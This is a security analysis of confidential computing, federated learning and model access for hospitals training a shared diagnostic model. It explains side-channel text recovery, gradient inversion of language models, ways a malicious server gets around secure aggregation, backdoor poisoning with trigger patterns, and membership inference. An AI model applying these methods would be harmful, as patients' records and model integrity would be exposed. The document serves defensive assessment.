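The hypervisor in this attack records only whether each of 100 neurons was active. If a neuron is active for a tenth of all tokens, each observation of it carries about 0.47 bits of information, so 100 independent neurons would supply 47 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only 17 bits. Real neurons carry overlapping information, which lowers the total, but the margin is wide. To reconstruct the text, the attacker runs a copy of the model, tries likely next tokens in turn, and keeps the first one that produces the observed pattern.

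Jo and colleagues recovered both prompts and answers from an Intel TDX virtual machine. The recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures matching word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack slowed the service by 3.7 to 7.2 percent. Unlike TDXRay, it doesn't require access to the service as a customer, but it does require the underlying model's weights, which anyone can download for open models. It works only on services that skip inactive neurons, and the researchers studied models running on the main processor, not on GPUs. A provider can turn this shortcut off but loses the speed it adds. The shortcut had cut computation by 32 percent for one model.

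The hospitals are less exposed than a chatbot company because their model reads images and has no tokenizer, and an ordinary image model uses all its weights for every scan. They would still need to check the software that decompresses the image files, since its memory accesses can depend on the picture.

### What patches can fix

The attacks differ in what it takes to remove the weakness and in who has to do it.

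| Attack | What removes the weakness | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap and TEE.fail | Memory encryption that never repeats a ciphertext | Chip makers, in new processors |
| Battering RAM | A move from DDR4 to DDR5 memory | Operator |
| DDRop | Memory encryption with freshness | Chip makers, in new processors |
| Mior and Skyfall | Firmware and microcode updates | AMD, server makers and operator |
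| TDXRay | A tokenizer with uniform memory access | AI provider |
| SparSEEty | Loading all the weights for every token | AI provider |

The software fixes for TDXRay and SparSEEty close two specific leaks, but the hypervisor can still observe memory accesses. Hornetz and colleagues propose hardware changes that would limit what it can observe, such as caches that separate the operator's data from the customer's and an option to forbid page blocking. They also suggest that a protected machine could watch for the unusual number of page faults that the attack causes.

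Better memory encryption will take longer. Chuang and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to provide the stronger guarantees at terabyte scale without giving up performance or capacity, and they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### Do guarded data centres make up for it?

Intel and AMD never promised to stop interposers. Intel stated the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021, four years before WireTap. Both companies expect the operator to secure the building, which stops many adversaries. A burglar would have trouble getting to the right server, and an administrator who works remotely cannot install an interposer.

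The argument is much weaker when the operator is the adversary, because the guards work for the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues list as threats technicians and contractors with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and legal orders that compel physical access. A secure building doesn't protect a hospital's data from a foreign court that can order the building's owner to open the server.

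Guards at the hospitals' data centre also do not protect against a key extracted from a server elsewhere. Some blockchain networks let anyone with a machine that passes attestation join from any location. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest participant in one of them, BuilderNet, could steal configuration secrets and profit from seeing other people's trades in advance.

One remedy is to accept reports only from particular processors known to be in a secure building, which would exclude the attacker with a server at home. Intel says owners can identify the machines they control by the certificates those machines present during attestation. But the hospitals would again have to trust the operator, both to say which machines are in its building and to keep interposers out of them.

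ANSSI found in October 2025 that confidential computing is not enough by itself to meet section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the French security standard for cloud services. That section covers protection from non-European law. Evidence since then also supports the agency's warning about administrators who mount targeted attacks. DDRop broke the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system with cheap parts, and Mior, Skyfall and TDXRay need no interposer.

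Confidential computing does make untargeted snooping much harder. An administrator who could once copy any customer's memory with an ordinary command now has to find an unpatched flaw, alter a machine or build an attack around one program. A patched system with strict attestation is worth having for hospitals that trust their operator as a company but worry about individual employees or stolen passwords. ANSSI's advice to use their own hardware still holds for hospitals that believe the operator might attack them deliberately, or that a state might order it to.

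## What can the server learn in federated learning?

In federated learning, the hospitals keep their training records and send the cloud operator's server only model updates, which can contain enough information to reconstruct the records. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from a server that follows the protocol. A malicious server can still learn them unless the participants check which model the server sends them and who else is taking part.

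### One round of federated averaging

In federated averaging, the hospitals and the server repeat the same four steps in every round:

1. The server sends the current model to the hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains its copy for several steps. In each step it takes a small batch of its records, computes how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The list of these rates of change is called the gradient.
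3. Each hospital sends back its new weights.
4. The server averages them, counting hospitals with more records more heavily, and uses the result as the next model.

If n_A, n_B and n_C are the numbers of records, and w_A, w_B and w_C are the values that the hospitals return for one weight, the new value is

w = (n_A·w_A + n_B·w_B + n_C·w_C) / (n_A + n_B + n_C)

Suppose a model weight starts at 0.50. Hospital A has 200 records and returns 0.80, B has 100 and returns 0.40, and C has 100 and returns 0.75. The server averages these values in proportion to record count, so the new weight is (160 + 40 + 75) / 400, or about 0.69. In a simpler variant, federated SGD, each hospital takes a single training step and sends the gradient instead of the updated weight. Researchers test many attacks on this variant because it gives the server a clearer signal.

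Because federated learning leaves patient records at the hospitals, a thief who breaks into the combining server finds no scans, and a court that orders the cloud operator to hand over the training records gets none. The thief or the court would have to go to each hospital separately.

### How an update gives away a record

Many networks contain layers that compute

z = Wx + b

where x is the input, W holds the weights and b is a constant called the bias. During training, the hospital's software works out δ, the rate at which the model's error changes with z. Each weight affects z in proportion to its input, so the gradient for the weights is δ·x. The gradient for the bias is just δ. Anyone who sees both can divide one by the other and get x.

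Suppose hospital C trains on a single record, x = (3, 5). The server receives a weight gradient of δx = (0.6, 1.0) and a bias gradient of δ = 0.2. Dividing the first by the second gives (3, 5), the original record. If C sends the changes in its weights and bias instead of the gradients, all three numbers are multiplied by the step size, which cancels out in the division.

A batch of several records makes this harder because their gradients are added together. If the batch also contains the record (8, 0) with δ = 0.3, the weight gradients add up to (3.0, 1.0) and the bias gradients to 0.5. Dividing the first sum by the second gives (6, 2), which matches neither record.

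This protection can fail in the many networks that use ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero when its input is negative. A record that gives a neuron a negative input contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch activates the neuron, the division works again and reveals that record.

Taking several local steps before sending an update also mixes records together, because each step usually uses a different batch. This doesn't help if the steps reuse the same record. For example, two steps on (3, 5), with δ equal to 0.2 and then 0.1, add up to (0.9, 1.5) and 0.3, and dividing the first by the second still gives (3, 5). Local steps do hinder attacks that require the exact model used to compute each gradient, since the server sees only the start and end of the training.

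In most image networks, the layers of this kind come near the end, so dividing recovers internal features, not the scan itself. An attacker can then search for the scan. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the usual method. The attacker starts with random data, computes its gradient, and adjusts the data until its gradient matches the observed one. This requires the model's design and weights, which the server has. Reconstructing training data from updates, by any method, is called gradient inversion.

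### How much current attacks recover

For a long time, text was harder to recover than images because an attacker can't adjust a word slightly, unlike a pixel. Recent attacks use the structure of the gradient instead of making small adjustments.

A language model represents each token as a list of d numbers, and the gradient of its first attention layer combines the lists for the tokens in the batch. If d were 3 and the batch contained two tokens, the gradient would cover only a plane in three-dimensional space, and the attacker could rule out every token outside that plane. With three or more tokens, the gradient would usually fill the whole space, so the attacker could not rule out any tokens. DAGER, a 2024 attack, relies on this kind of test and therefore becomes ineffective as the number of tokens approaches d, which is typically several hundred to several thousand in real models.

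Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, replaced DAGER's yes-or-no test with a search that gradually moves the guessed tokens closer to the plane. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, first generate candidate sentences and then choose the few whose gradients best add up to the observed one. Both assume an honest-but-curious server that sees one participant's gradient. Their scores measure how much of the original text the attack recovered, with 100 for a perfect match:

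| Attack by | Model | Batch | Text-overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 1 passage of 16 tokens | 98.8 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 8 passages of 16 tokens | 92.2 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | EmbeddingGemma-300M | 16 passages of 16 tokens | 60.3 |
| Li and Li | GPT-J-6B | 4 film reviews | 89.3 |
| Li and Li | GPT-J-6B | 8 film reviews | 73.5 |
| Li and Li | GPT-J-6B | 16 film reviews | 76.4 |

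DAGER scored 31.6 on the same batches of 16 reviews. Li and Li report that their attack still recovers meaningful text from batches of 128. Small differences between their scores mean little, since 16 reviews should not be easier to recover than eight.

Training only a small number of weights does not necessarily stop the server from recovering users' text. Many organisations fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers text from the gradients of these added weights, including from the combined gradient of two users.

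Local steps did little to protect text when Li and Li attacked the small language model GPT-2. Their attack scored 99.1 after two passes through the local data and 95.3 after ten. It scored highest when each step changed the model least, presumably because the server's copy was then close to the local models it never received.

Results for images are more mixed. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these attacks, found that an honest-but-curious server can generally reconstruct single images accurately but struggles with larger batches and larger images. That is encouraging for the hospitals, whose scans are large. But *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) cites an attack that recovered high-quality training images from a single update after about 15,000 local steps, so the hospitals should not rely on their training settings alone.

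Adding random noise to the gradient is a more dependable defence. Kalikman and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every number in the gradient. The attack's score fell from 98.8 to 71.1 for a single passage, and from 92.2 to 19.4 for eight passages. The model's accuracy on a question-answering test hardly fell until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the largest amount they tried against the attack. A defender could probably have added more noise with little loss of accuracy, at least for this model and task.

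Defences that happen to stop one attack are less reliable. When Kalikman and colleagues stored gradients in a less precise number format, as many training systems do, the DAGER attack's score dropped to zero, but their own attack lost fewer than five points.

### Masks that cancel out

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates by having each pair of hospitals agree on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

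Suppose that hospitals A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 1 for one of the model's weights. A and B share the mask 5, A and C share 3, and B and C share 9:

- A sends 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.
- B sends 7 − 5 + 9 = 11.
- C sends 1 − 3 − 9 = −11.

The server adds the three messages and gets 12, the same as 4 + 7 + 1. Real protocols draw the masks from a very large range and let the numbers wrap around, as in secret sharing, so that each message looks random. An update can contain millions of numbers, and agreeing on a mask for each would be slow, so each pair of hospitals uses a key exchange, like the one in TLS, to agree on a short secret. Both hospitals then feed the secret into the same random-number generator to produce all their masks.

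If A and B collude with the server, they can tell it the masks they share with C. The server then adds those masks, 3 and 9, to C's message of −11 and gets C's value, 1. One colluding hospital is not enough. If only A reveals its masks, the server can remove them to get 16 from B's message and −8 from C's, but the mask of 9 that B and C share still hides both values.

If hospital C goes offline and its message never arrives, the server gets 12 + 11 = 23. The correct sum for A and B is 11, and the extra 12 comes from the masks they shared with C. To let the server remove these masks, each hospital splits its masking key into pieces in advance and gives them to the others. Any t participants can then rebuild the key together.

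A dishonest server could abuse this by falsely claiming that C has gone offline. The others would help it rebuild C's masks, and it could then unmask the message that C sent. To prevent this, each hospital also adds a private mask and shares pieces of that too. If C's private mask is 20, it sends 9 instead of −11. A server that has only the masks 3 and 9 gets 21, which still includes the private mask of 20. The other hospitals help the server remove either C's shared masks or C's private mask, but never both.

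Jiang and colleagues explain when this fails. If x of s participants collude with the server, it can tell one group of honest participants that C is offline and another group that C is online. It collects enough pieces from both groups if

x ≥ 2t − s

With three hospitals, if any two can rebuild a key, then 2t − s = 1, and the trick works with the help of one dishonest hospital. If rebuilding takes all three, the trick no longer works, but a network failure at one hospital stops the round.

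The protocol also needs a way to confirm which hospital each public key belongs to. The server usually relays the hospitals' messages, so without this check it could replace their keys with its own. Three hospitals can exchange keys at a meeting, but a system with thousands of phones needs a trusted registry, known as a public key infrastructure.

### What the sum still reveals

Secure aggregation hides which participant contributed what, but the server still sees the sum of their updates. That sum is itself an update, computed from all the participants' records, and whether the server can recover those records from it depends largely on how many records were used.

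Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, recovered whole sentences from summed gradients. The attacker in their study is another participant, but a server that sees only the sum would have essentially the same information. The attacker proposes candidate sentences and checks whether each one's gradient is in the sum. Subtracting the gradients of confirmed sentences then makes the remaining ones easier to find.

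In one test, four participants each used 32 sentences from film reviews to help train Pythia-160M, a small language model. The attack recovered 51 of the 128 sentences word for word on the first pass and 100 by the end. When the researchers raised the total to 512 sentences, recovery dropped to between 41 and 43 percent, and with enough text it approached zero. The attack also did worse on longer passages. In a test on 32 passages from emails, it recovered all 32 at lengths of up to 48 tokens, but at 96 tokens a third of the sentences it reported were wrong.

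The full attack works only on models with a particular internal layout, which Pythia and GPT-J have. A reduced version works on other models, but less precisely. Adding random noise to the gradients cut exact recovery to zero at every noise level the researchers tried. Capping the size of the gradients, another common defence, made no difference.

This attack shows that adding up the updates of three or four participants does not by itself make the records unrecoverable. Nobody has shown that the attack works on medical scans.

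### When the server sends different models

Secure aggregation's guarantees cover how the updates are added up, but not the model that the server sends out at the start of the round, on which every update depends.

In November 2021, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed how a malicious server could exploit this. The server sends the real model to its victim, hospital C, and a sabotaged one to A and B. In the sabotaged model, the weights of a ReLU layer are all zero and the biases are negative. The layer outputs zero for every scan, so the gradient is zero too. Secure aggregation then works exactly as designed:

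0 + 0 + u_C = u_C

The server can see participant C's individual update and try to reconstruct C's training data from it. With federated averaging, participants A and B return the sabotaged weights unchanged, and the server subtracts these known weights from the aggregate to isolate C's update. The attack works with any number of participants, needs no accomplices among them, and would work even if the secure aggregation protocol were perfect.

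A and B could easily notice that their gradients are all zero, although C, the only one harmed, would see nothing unusual. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a second attack that is harder to spot. The server trains the victim's model so that two chosen parameters receive a nonzero gradient only if a particular image is in the batch. In everyone else's model, the server forces the gradient to zero for just those two parameters. If their summed gradient is not zero, the victim probably has the image.

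In tests on small photographs, this method was about 99 percent accurate for batches of up to 128 images. It never missed the target image, but similar images sometimes caused false positives. A server that already had a patient's scan could use the method to find out whether hospital C had trained on it, and so whether the patient had been treated there.

A server can also work out one participant's value by comparing rounds. If the values from A, B and C add up to 12 in one round, and those from A and B alone add up to 11 in the next, C's value must be 1, provided that A's and B's values haven't changed. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this kind, which works only if the server sends the same model every time and the participants reuse the same data. Hospitals with a fixed set of patients might well reuse the same data, so they should check that the model changes between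 rounds.

### Surrounding one victim with fake participants

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that defeats secure aggregation even when participants also add noise. The attack suits services with many anonymous users, such as a phone keyboard that learns from what people type. The server picks one victim for a round and fills all the other places with fake participants it controls. The fake participants send zeros, so the sum the server receives is just the victim's update.

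The noise fails for a similar reason. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result, and it requires a certain amount of noise in the sum. The participants split this noise between them, so in a round of 100, each adds noise with about a tenth of the standard deviation it would need to protect itself alone. Fake participants add none, which leaves the victim with only its own small share.

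The server also alters the model's weights so that each neuron responds to few records, which makes the division described earlier work more often. The same record may show up in dozens of neurons, each time with different noise, and averaging these copies removes much of the noise.

Boenisch and colleagues tested how much honest company the victim needs. Each round had 50 participants with 20 small images each, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 were fake:

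| Honest participants, including the victim | Victim's images that the server could isolate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% |
| 3 | 73.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% |
| 20 | 25.0% |
| 40 | 0% |

The paper's text gives 95 percent for the first row. The recovered images were noisy, and the network was simple and unusually easy to attack, so a hospital's image model would probably leak less. Still, the second row suggests that two honest partners provide little protection.

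Creating fake participants takes money and access, but Google researchers once added 189 devices of their own to the live training of the company's Gboard keyboard for a research project. Boenisch and colleagues also note that two or three employees are often enough to approve a change to a company's code. A few colluding insiders could therefore carry out the attack without the company's knowledge.

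### Later defences and what they assume

Inconsistent models are the easier problem to fix. Pasquini and colleagues proposed that participants sign a hash of the model they received and compare hashes before sending anything. Alternatively, each pair can compute its masks from their shared secret and the model. If two participants have different models, their masks do not cancel, and the server gets a meaningless sum. Both methods assume that participants can trust one another's public keys, and they do not stop a server that sends the same malicious model to everyone. A 2025 survey, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still lists inconsistent models as a threat and recommends consistency checks.

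Fake participants are harder to keep out, because the server normally decides who takes part. Even if 99 percent of 100,000 users are honest, the server could fill a round of a few hundred from the other 1,000. Jiang and colleagues take this choice away from the server. Each user's device combines its secret key with public information about the round to produce a random number, which determines whether it takes part, and a proof that other participants can check. The share of dishonest participants in a round then stays close to their share of all users, and rounds take less than 10 percent longer.

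This system relies on a key registry that the server does not control. If the server's owner can register thousands of fake users, a random draw will select many of them. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) instead runs the server inside a trusted execution environment and has randomly chosen participants audit it. This approach also fails if too many of those participants are corrupt.

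Participants can also inspect the model before they train on it. Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that attacks by malicious servers are less dangerous in practice than they appear, because an attack that recovers a lot of data leaves visible traces. Some attacks insert an extra layer, and standard software libraries reject or ignore a layer that the participant's own copy of the model lacks. Others set the first layers to pass images through unchanged, which a simple check of the weights can detect.

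The hardest case Wang and Li consider is SEER, an attack in which the server hides its changes by training them into the model. SEER can extract an image from a batch of 512, but it depends on batch normalisation, which federated systems often avoid, and on participants taking only one local step. Wang and Li found it much weaker without these conditions. They also offer a statistical check that flags suspicious models before training begins.

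Their argument is persuasive for attacks that reconstruct whole images, but weaker for an attack that only tests whether one image is present, which can succeed by changing very little. Pasquini and colleagues doubted that participants could reliably notice their attack, because many gradients are zero in honest training too. Inspection also helps only if participants control the software that performs it, and phone users generally run an app supplied by the company whose server they would be checking.

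The hospitals are in a better position. They know who their partners are, so the server cannot add fake ones, and they can compare hashes over the phone to check that they all received the same model. They can also choose a network without batch normalisation and write their own checks. But there are only three of them, so combining their updates hides each hospital's contribution less well than it would in a larger group.

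Boenisch and colleagues recommend that participants who do not trust the server either stay out or add enough noise to protect themselves without anyone else's help. That much noise makes the model noticeably less accurate. Hospitals that collaborate because each has too few patients may lose most of what they hoped to gain.

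## What can the other participants do in federated learning?

Every participant in federated learning receives the shared model and contributes updates to it. A curious participant can search the model for traces of the others' records, and a malicious one can corrupt the model through its updates. Secure aggregation prevents neither attack, and because it hides individual updates from the server, it makes corrupt ones harder to find.

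### A few hospitals or millions of phones

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of federated learning. In cross-silo learning, up to about 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, all train in every round. In cross-device learning, the participants are phones or other small devices, from a few thousand to billions of them, and the server picks a tiny fraction for each round.

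A participating hospital is known to its partners and bound by a contract, but it sees every version of the model and supplies a large share of every average. Phone users are anonymous, so contracts do little to restrain them. An attacker can control many phones at once, though each phone has much less influence than a hospital. If the server picks a tenth of the phones at random each round, a given phone has only a 1 percent chance of taking part in both of the next two rounds.

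### What a curious partner can work out by subtraction

Hospitals A and B together can find C's model by subtracting their own from the shared average. If only A and B train together, A can do the same to B without any help, provided it knows how many records each of them has. For each weight, it solves the averaging formula for B's value:

w_B = ((n_A + n_B)·w − n_A·w_A) / n_B

Suppose A has 200 records and returned 0.80 for one weight, B has 100 records, and the new shared value is 0.70. Then B must have returned (300 × 0.70 − 200 × 0.80) / 100 = 0.50. By repeating this for every weight, A gets B's entire update and can try the same reconstruction methods as a curious server. Encrypting the updates on their way to the server does not prevent this, because A uses only its own update and the model it is entitled to receive.

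With C in the group, A gets only the combined update of B and C, and each further participant dilutes the others' records more. Reconstructing images is a little like solving equations, with one equation for each weight in the model and one unknown for each pixel value in the training images. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 such values. If every participant trains on 16 such images, one other participant adds about 790,000 unknowns and seven others add 5.5 million, but the number of equations stays the same. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) reports that every attack it tested on images of handwritten characters recovered less as more participants' updates went into the average.

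### Rebuilding a partner's images

The study by Wilson, at North Carolina State University, measured how far a single honest-but-curious participant can get in a small group. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker takes part in two consecutive rounds and subtracts one shared model from the next, which gives the average update.
2. It treats the whole group as one large participant and runs gradient inversion on that update.
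3. It uses an image-generating model to sharpen the results.

The attacker has to know how many images the group trained on, but it can find this number by trial and error. Its own images are part of the average, so it can try different totals until it recovers those images clearly. It can find an unknown learning rate in the same way.

Each participant in the main tests trained for three steps on 16 images. The attacker recovered recognisable images from groups of two, four and eight participants. In a group of 16, some images were clear, but others were distorted or unrecognisable. Larger batches also made the recovered images worse, and so did more local steps in large groups.

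Three hospitals are well within the dangerous range, although their training would probably be harder to attack than Wilson's. Each simulated participant reused one small batch for a whole round, whereas a hospital would normally work through hundreds of scans in different batches. The attack also took place after the first round, and it works best on simple models with little training. One of the two sharpening methods is designed to produce a realistic picture rather than an accurate one, so an attacker could get a convincing scan with invented details.

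An earlier attack, FedInverse, works best on complex models after many rounds of training, so longer training is not a complete defence. FedInverse is also less sensitive to the size of the group, but Wilson found that the images it produces look much less like the originals.

### Poisoning the shared model

A malicious participant can change what the model learns. Untargeted poisoning makes the model worse at everything. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a white square in the corner of an image and a natural feature such as a car being green. Hospital C could train its copy of the model to call any scan with a white square "benign". Its partners' tests would not reveal this, because none of their scans has a square.

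Plain averaging lets one participant outweigh the rest. Suppose the three hospitals count equally, A and B send changes of +0.2 and +0.1 for one weight, and C wants the shared weight to fall by about 1. C multiplies its intended change by three and sends −3.0. The average is

(0.2 + 0.1 − 3.0) / 3 = −0.9

C could also lie about how many records it has. If A has 200, B has 100 and C claims 9,700, C's model gets 97 percent of the weight, and the server cannot check the claim because it never sees the records. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for backdoors, avoids this by giving all participants equal weight. With real hospitals, this would give a small clinic as much weight as a large teaching hospital.

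### Aggregation rules that resist outliers

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. If five participants send +0.1, +0.2, +0.2, +0.3 and −10, the average is −1.84, but the median is +0.2. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values gives about +0.17. Krum compares whole updates instead of single weights. It measures how far each update is from its nearest neighbours and keeps only the one with the smallest total distance.

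| Rule | Attackers it can tolerate among n participants | Among 3 | Among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Fewer than half | 1 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | As many as it drops from each end, which must be fewer than half | 1 | 9 |
| Krum | m, where 2m + 2 < n | 0 | 8 |

These limits only keep the result close to the honest updates. If hospital C is the attacker and A and B are honest, the median always lies between the two honest values. But if A treats mostly children and B mostly adults, those values may be far apart, and C can choose any point between them. An honest hospital with unusual patients also looks like an outlier, so a robust rule may discard what the model could have learned from the rarest cases, which are the reason the hospitals are working together.

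### How often the attacks succeed

Dao and colleagues assumed that an attacker controls 10 percent of the participants. In their main image test, the server picked 10 of 100 participants at random each round, and the attack lasted 300 rounds. The table shows how often the trigger worked, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The last column shows a different attack, in which the malicious participants send scaled-up updates in a single round.

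| Rule | Fixed trigger | Optimised trigger (IBA) | Scaled updates in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 100% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 100% | 75.8% |

The median and the trimmed mean did not stop the patient attack with a fixed trigger, because its updates differ only slightly from honest ones. Krum stopped that attack but failed against scaled updates, which are far from the honest updates but close to one another, so Krum treats them as the consensus. None of the four rules stopped the optimised trigger, but that result overstates the effect of poisoning, because such triggers fooled the model up to 60 percent of the time even before the attack began.

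Other researchers find the danger exaggerated. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six backdoor attacks with 1 to 10 percent of participants malicious, random participant selection, uneven data and unreliable connections. The attacks' success became erratic under these conditions. On Texas100, a dataset of hospital discharge records, one attack stayed effective but three others mostly failed. On shopping data, another attack worked well when attackers made up one particular share of participants, but it ruined the model's normal accuracy, which users would notice.

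Chen and colleagues also criticise studies that put a fixed number of attackers in every round. They calculate that if the server picks 10 of 100 participants, an attacker has to control 71 of the 100 to get at least four of the ten places almost every time.

This is reassuring for a phone keyboard but not for the hospitals. One malicious hospital out of three is 33 percent of the participants, and it takes part in every round. Chen and colleagues call such conditions unrealistic for phones, but a small group of organisations normally trains under them. In *XFED* (2026), which studies attackers who do not coordinate, damage to a model protected by a filter called SignGuard rose from 22 to 73 on the paper's measure when the malicious share of participants rose from 5 to 20 percent.

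Fenaux and colleagues tested the worst case, an attacker who knows the defence and sees all the honest updates before sending its own. They broke 13 defences with at most four malicious participants out of 20, and sometimes with only one. They explain that filters catch updates far from the honest ones, while retraining the finished model on clean data erases only weak backdoors. An attacker facing just one of these defences can therefore adjust the strength of its update to get past it.

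Three combinations of the two worked in every setting they tested, even against this attacker. The server needs some clean data for the retraining. In their main tests, 2,000 images were enough, slightly fewer than one participant's average share. A hospital could supply that many scans, but the other participants would have to trust it not to poison the model during retraining.

### Hiding updates also hides poison

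Most of these filters need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. In the earlier masking example, the hospitals' values of 4, 7 and 1 add up to 12. If hospital C submits −100 instead of 1, its masked message still looks random, and the server gets a sum of −89. The server can detect that something is wrong but not which hospital is responsible. A carefully designed backdoor would change the sum too little for the server to detect.

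Dao and colleagues state that their server can read every update, so their results for Krum do not apply to a system with secure aggregation. The hospitals have to decide whether they are more worried about the server reading their updates or about a malicious partner. Many software platforms leave them little choice, and 11 of the 14 that Chen and colleagues list have no defence against poisoning.

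Adding noise for privacy creates a similar conflict. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) examines systems in which each participant adds noise to its own update. The server used Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates. When 15 percent of participants were malicious, the model's error rate passed 60 percent, and when 20 percent were, it approached 80 percent. Noise makes honest updates differ more from one another, which probably makes false ones harder to detect.

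One way to reduce the conflict is to make participants prove that their hidden updates are not too large. Each hospital first sends a commitment to its update, which hides the update but prevents the hospital from changing it later. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the committed update is within an agreed limit and is the same one that the masked message contains, without revealing anything else. RoFL, a 2023 system that Chen and colleagues cite, works roughly this way. If the limit is 0.5 per weight, the server rejects C's −3.0, and C can shift the average of three by at most about 0.17 per round.

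The proofs take extra computation, and their benefit is limited even when they work perfectly. Dao and colleagues tested norm clipping, in which the server shrinks any update above a certain size. The server needs access to the updates to do this, but clipping restricts an attacker in much the same way as a proof would. It cut the success rate of the single-round attack from 99.4 percent to zero. Against the patient attack with a fixed trigger, the success rate fell only from 58.2 to 48.9 percent, because many small changes add up.

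The hospitals could combine such proofs with retraining the finished model on clean data, which does not require anyone to see individual updates. This fits the approach of Fenaux and colleagues, who count size limits among the defences against strong attacks. But the three combinations that worked in their tests all use filters that compare individual updates, so this one would need to be tested separately.

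### When a curious partner also cheats

*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "maliciously curious client", a participant that manipulates its own updates to reconstruct other participants' data from the shared model. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for a participant that may send anything.) This client doesn't fit the usual assumptions, because defences against poisoning usually assume that an attacker wants to damage the model, and defences against reconstruction often assume that a curious participant follows the protocol.

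Wilson's results suggest that a participant could keep the others exposed for longer by preventing the model from improving, because reconstruction works best while the model is poorly trained and the updates are large.

In tests with ten participants, Yue and colleagues found that robust aggregation and locally added noise sometimes made reconstruction easier. Robust aggregation can have this effect because averaging protects participants by mixing their updates, and some robust rules don't mix them. Krum passes on a single participant's update, so anyone who compares two successive models can recover that update. The median has a similar problem with three hospitals, because each weight in the new model is exactly the value that one hospital sent. Hospital A can recognise its own values, so it knows that every other value came from B or C.

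Encryption does not help either, because every participant needs a readable copy of the model to train it. A proof that updates are within bounds limits how much a participant can change the model, but not what the participant can learn from the updated model. Before adopting a robust aggregation rule, the hospitals should therefore test both whether it stops poisoning and whether it makes their scans easier to reconstruct.

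## Which attackers get in through the model's answers or a valid login?

Once the hospitals have trained their model, they sell access to clinics, which must be able to read the diagnoses they receive. With homomorphic encryption, the clinic receives an encrypted diagnosis that it can decrypt. With confidential computing, the diagnosis arrives over a connection that only the clinic can read. Federated learning has no effect at this stage. All three techniques are working as intended when an authorised user gets the correct answer, so their threat models exclude an attacker who has an account or steals one.

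### Testing whether a patient was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. If most of the hospitals' training scans came from patients with one rare disease, learning that someone's scan was among them practically reveals the diagnosis. To run the test, the attacker needs a copy of the scan, which an insurer might have.

These attacks work because a model usually fits its training records slightly better than new ones. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, looked for this difference in the tokens that a language model predicts wrongly. Training raises the probability of the correct token most where the model was doing badly, and some of that increase remains even if the model still prefers another token. The attacker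 runs a text through both the fine-tuned model and the public model it was built from, and compares the probabilities on a logarithmic scale:

score = total increase at wrongly predicted tokens / total decrease at wrongly predicted tokens

Suppose a patient note has four such tokens, and fine-tuning changed their scores by +0.9, +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3. The note scores 1.8 / 0.3 = 6. A note that was not in the training data might have changes of +0.4, +0.2, −0.5 and −0.3, which give 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The attacker picks a threshold and treats every note that scores above it as training data.

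The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unseen passages, the attack identified 66.3 percent of the training passages. They also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA's small set of added weights, using a collection of news articles:

| Model | Found after full fine-tuning | Found after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
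| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA therefore helps a lot against this attack, although less as models grow.

Even with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, false identifications can outnumber correct ones if few of the people tested were in the training data. If an insurer tests 10,000 people and 100 of them were in the training set, an attack that detects 66.3 percent of those 100 would correctly identify about 66 people and wrongly identify about 99. The attack also needs the probability of each token, which a service can withhold by returning only text.

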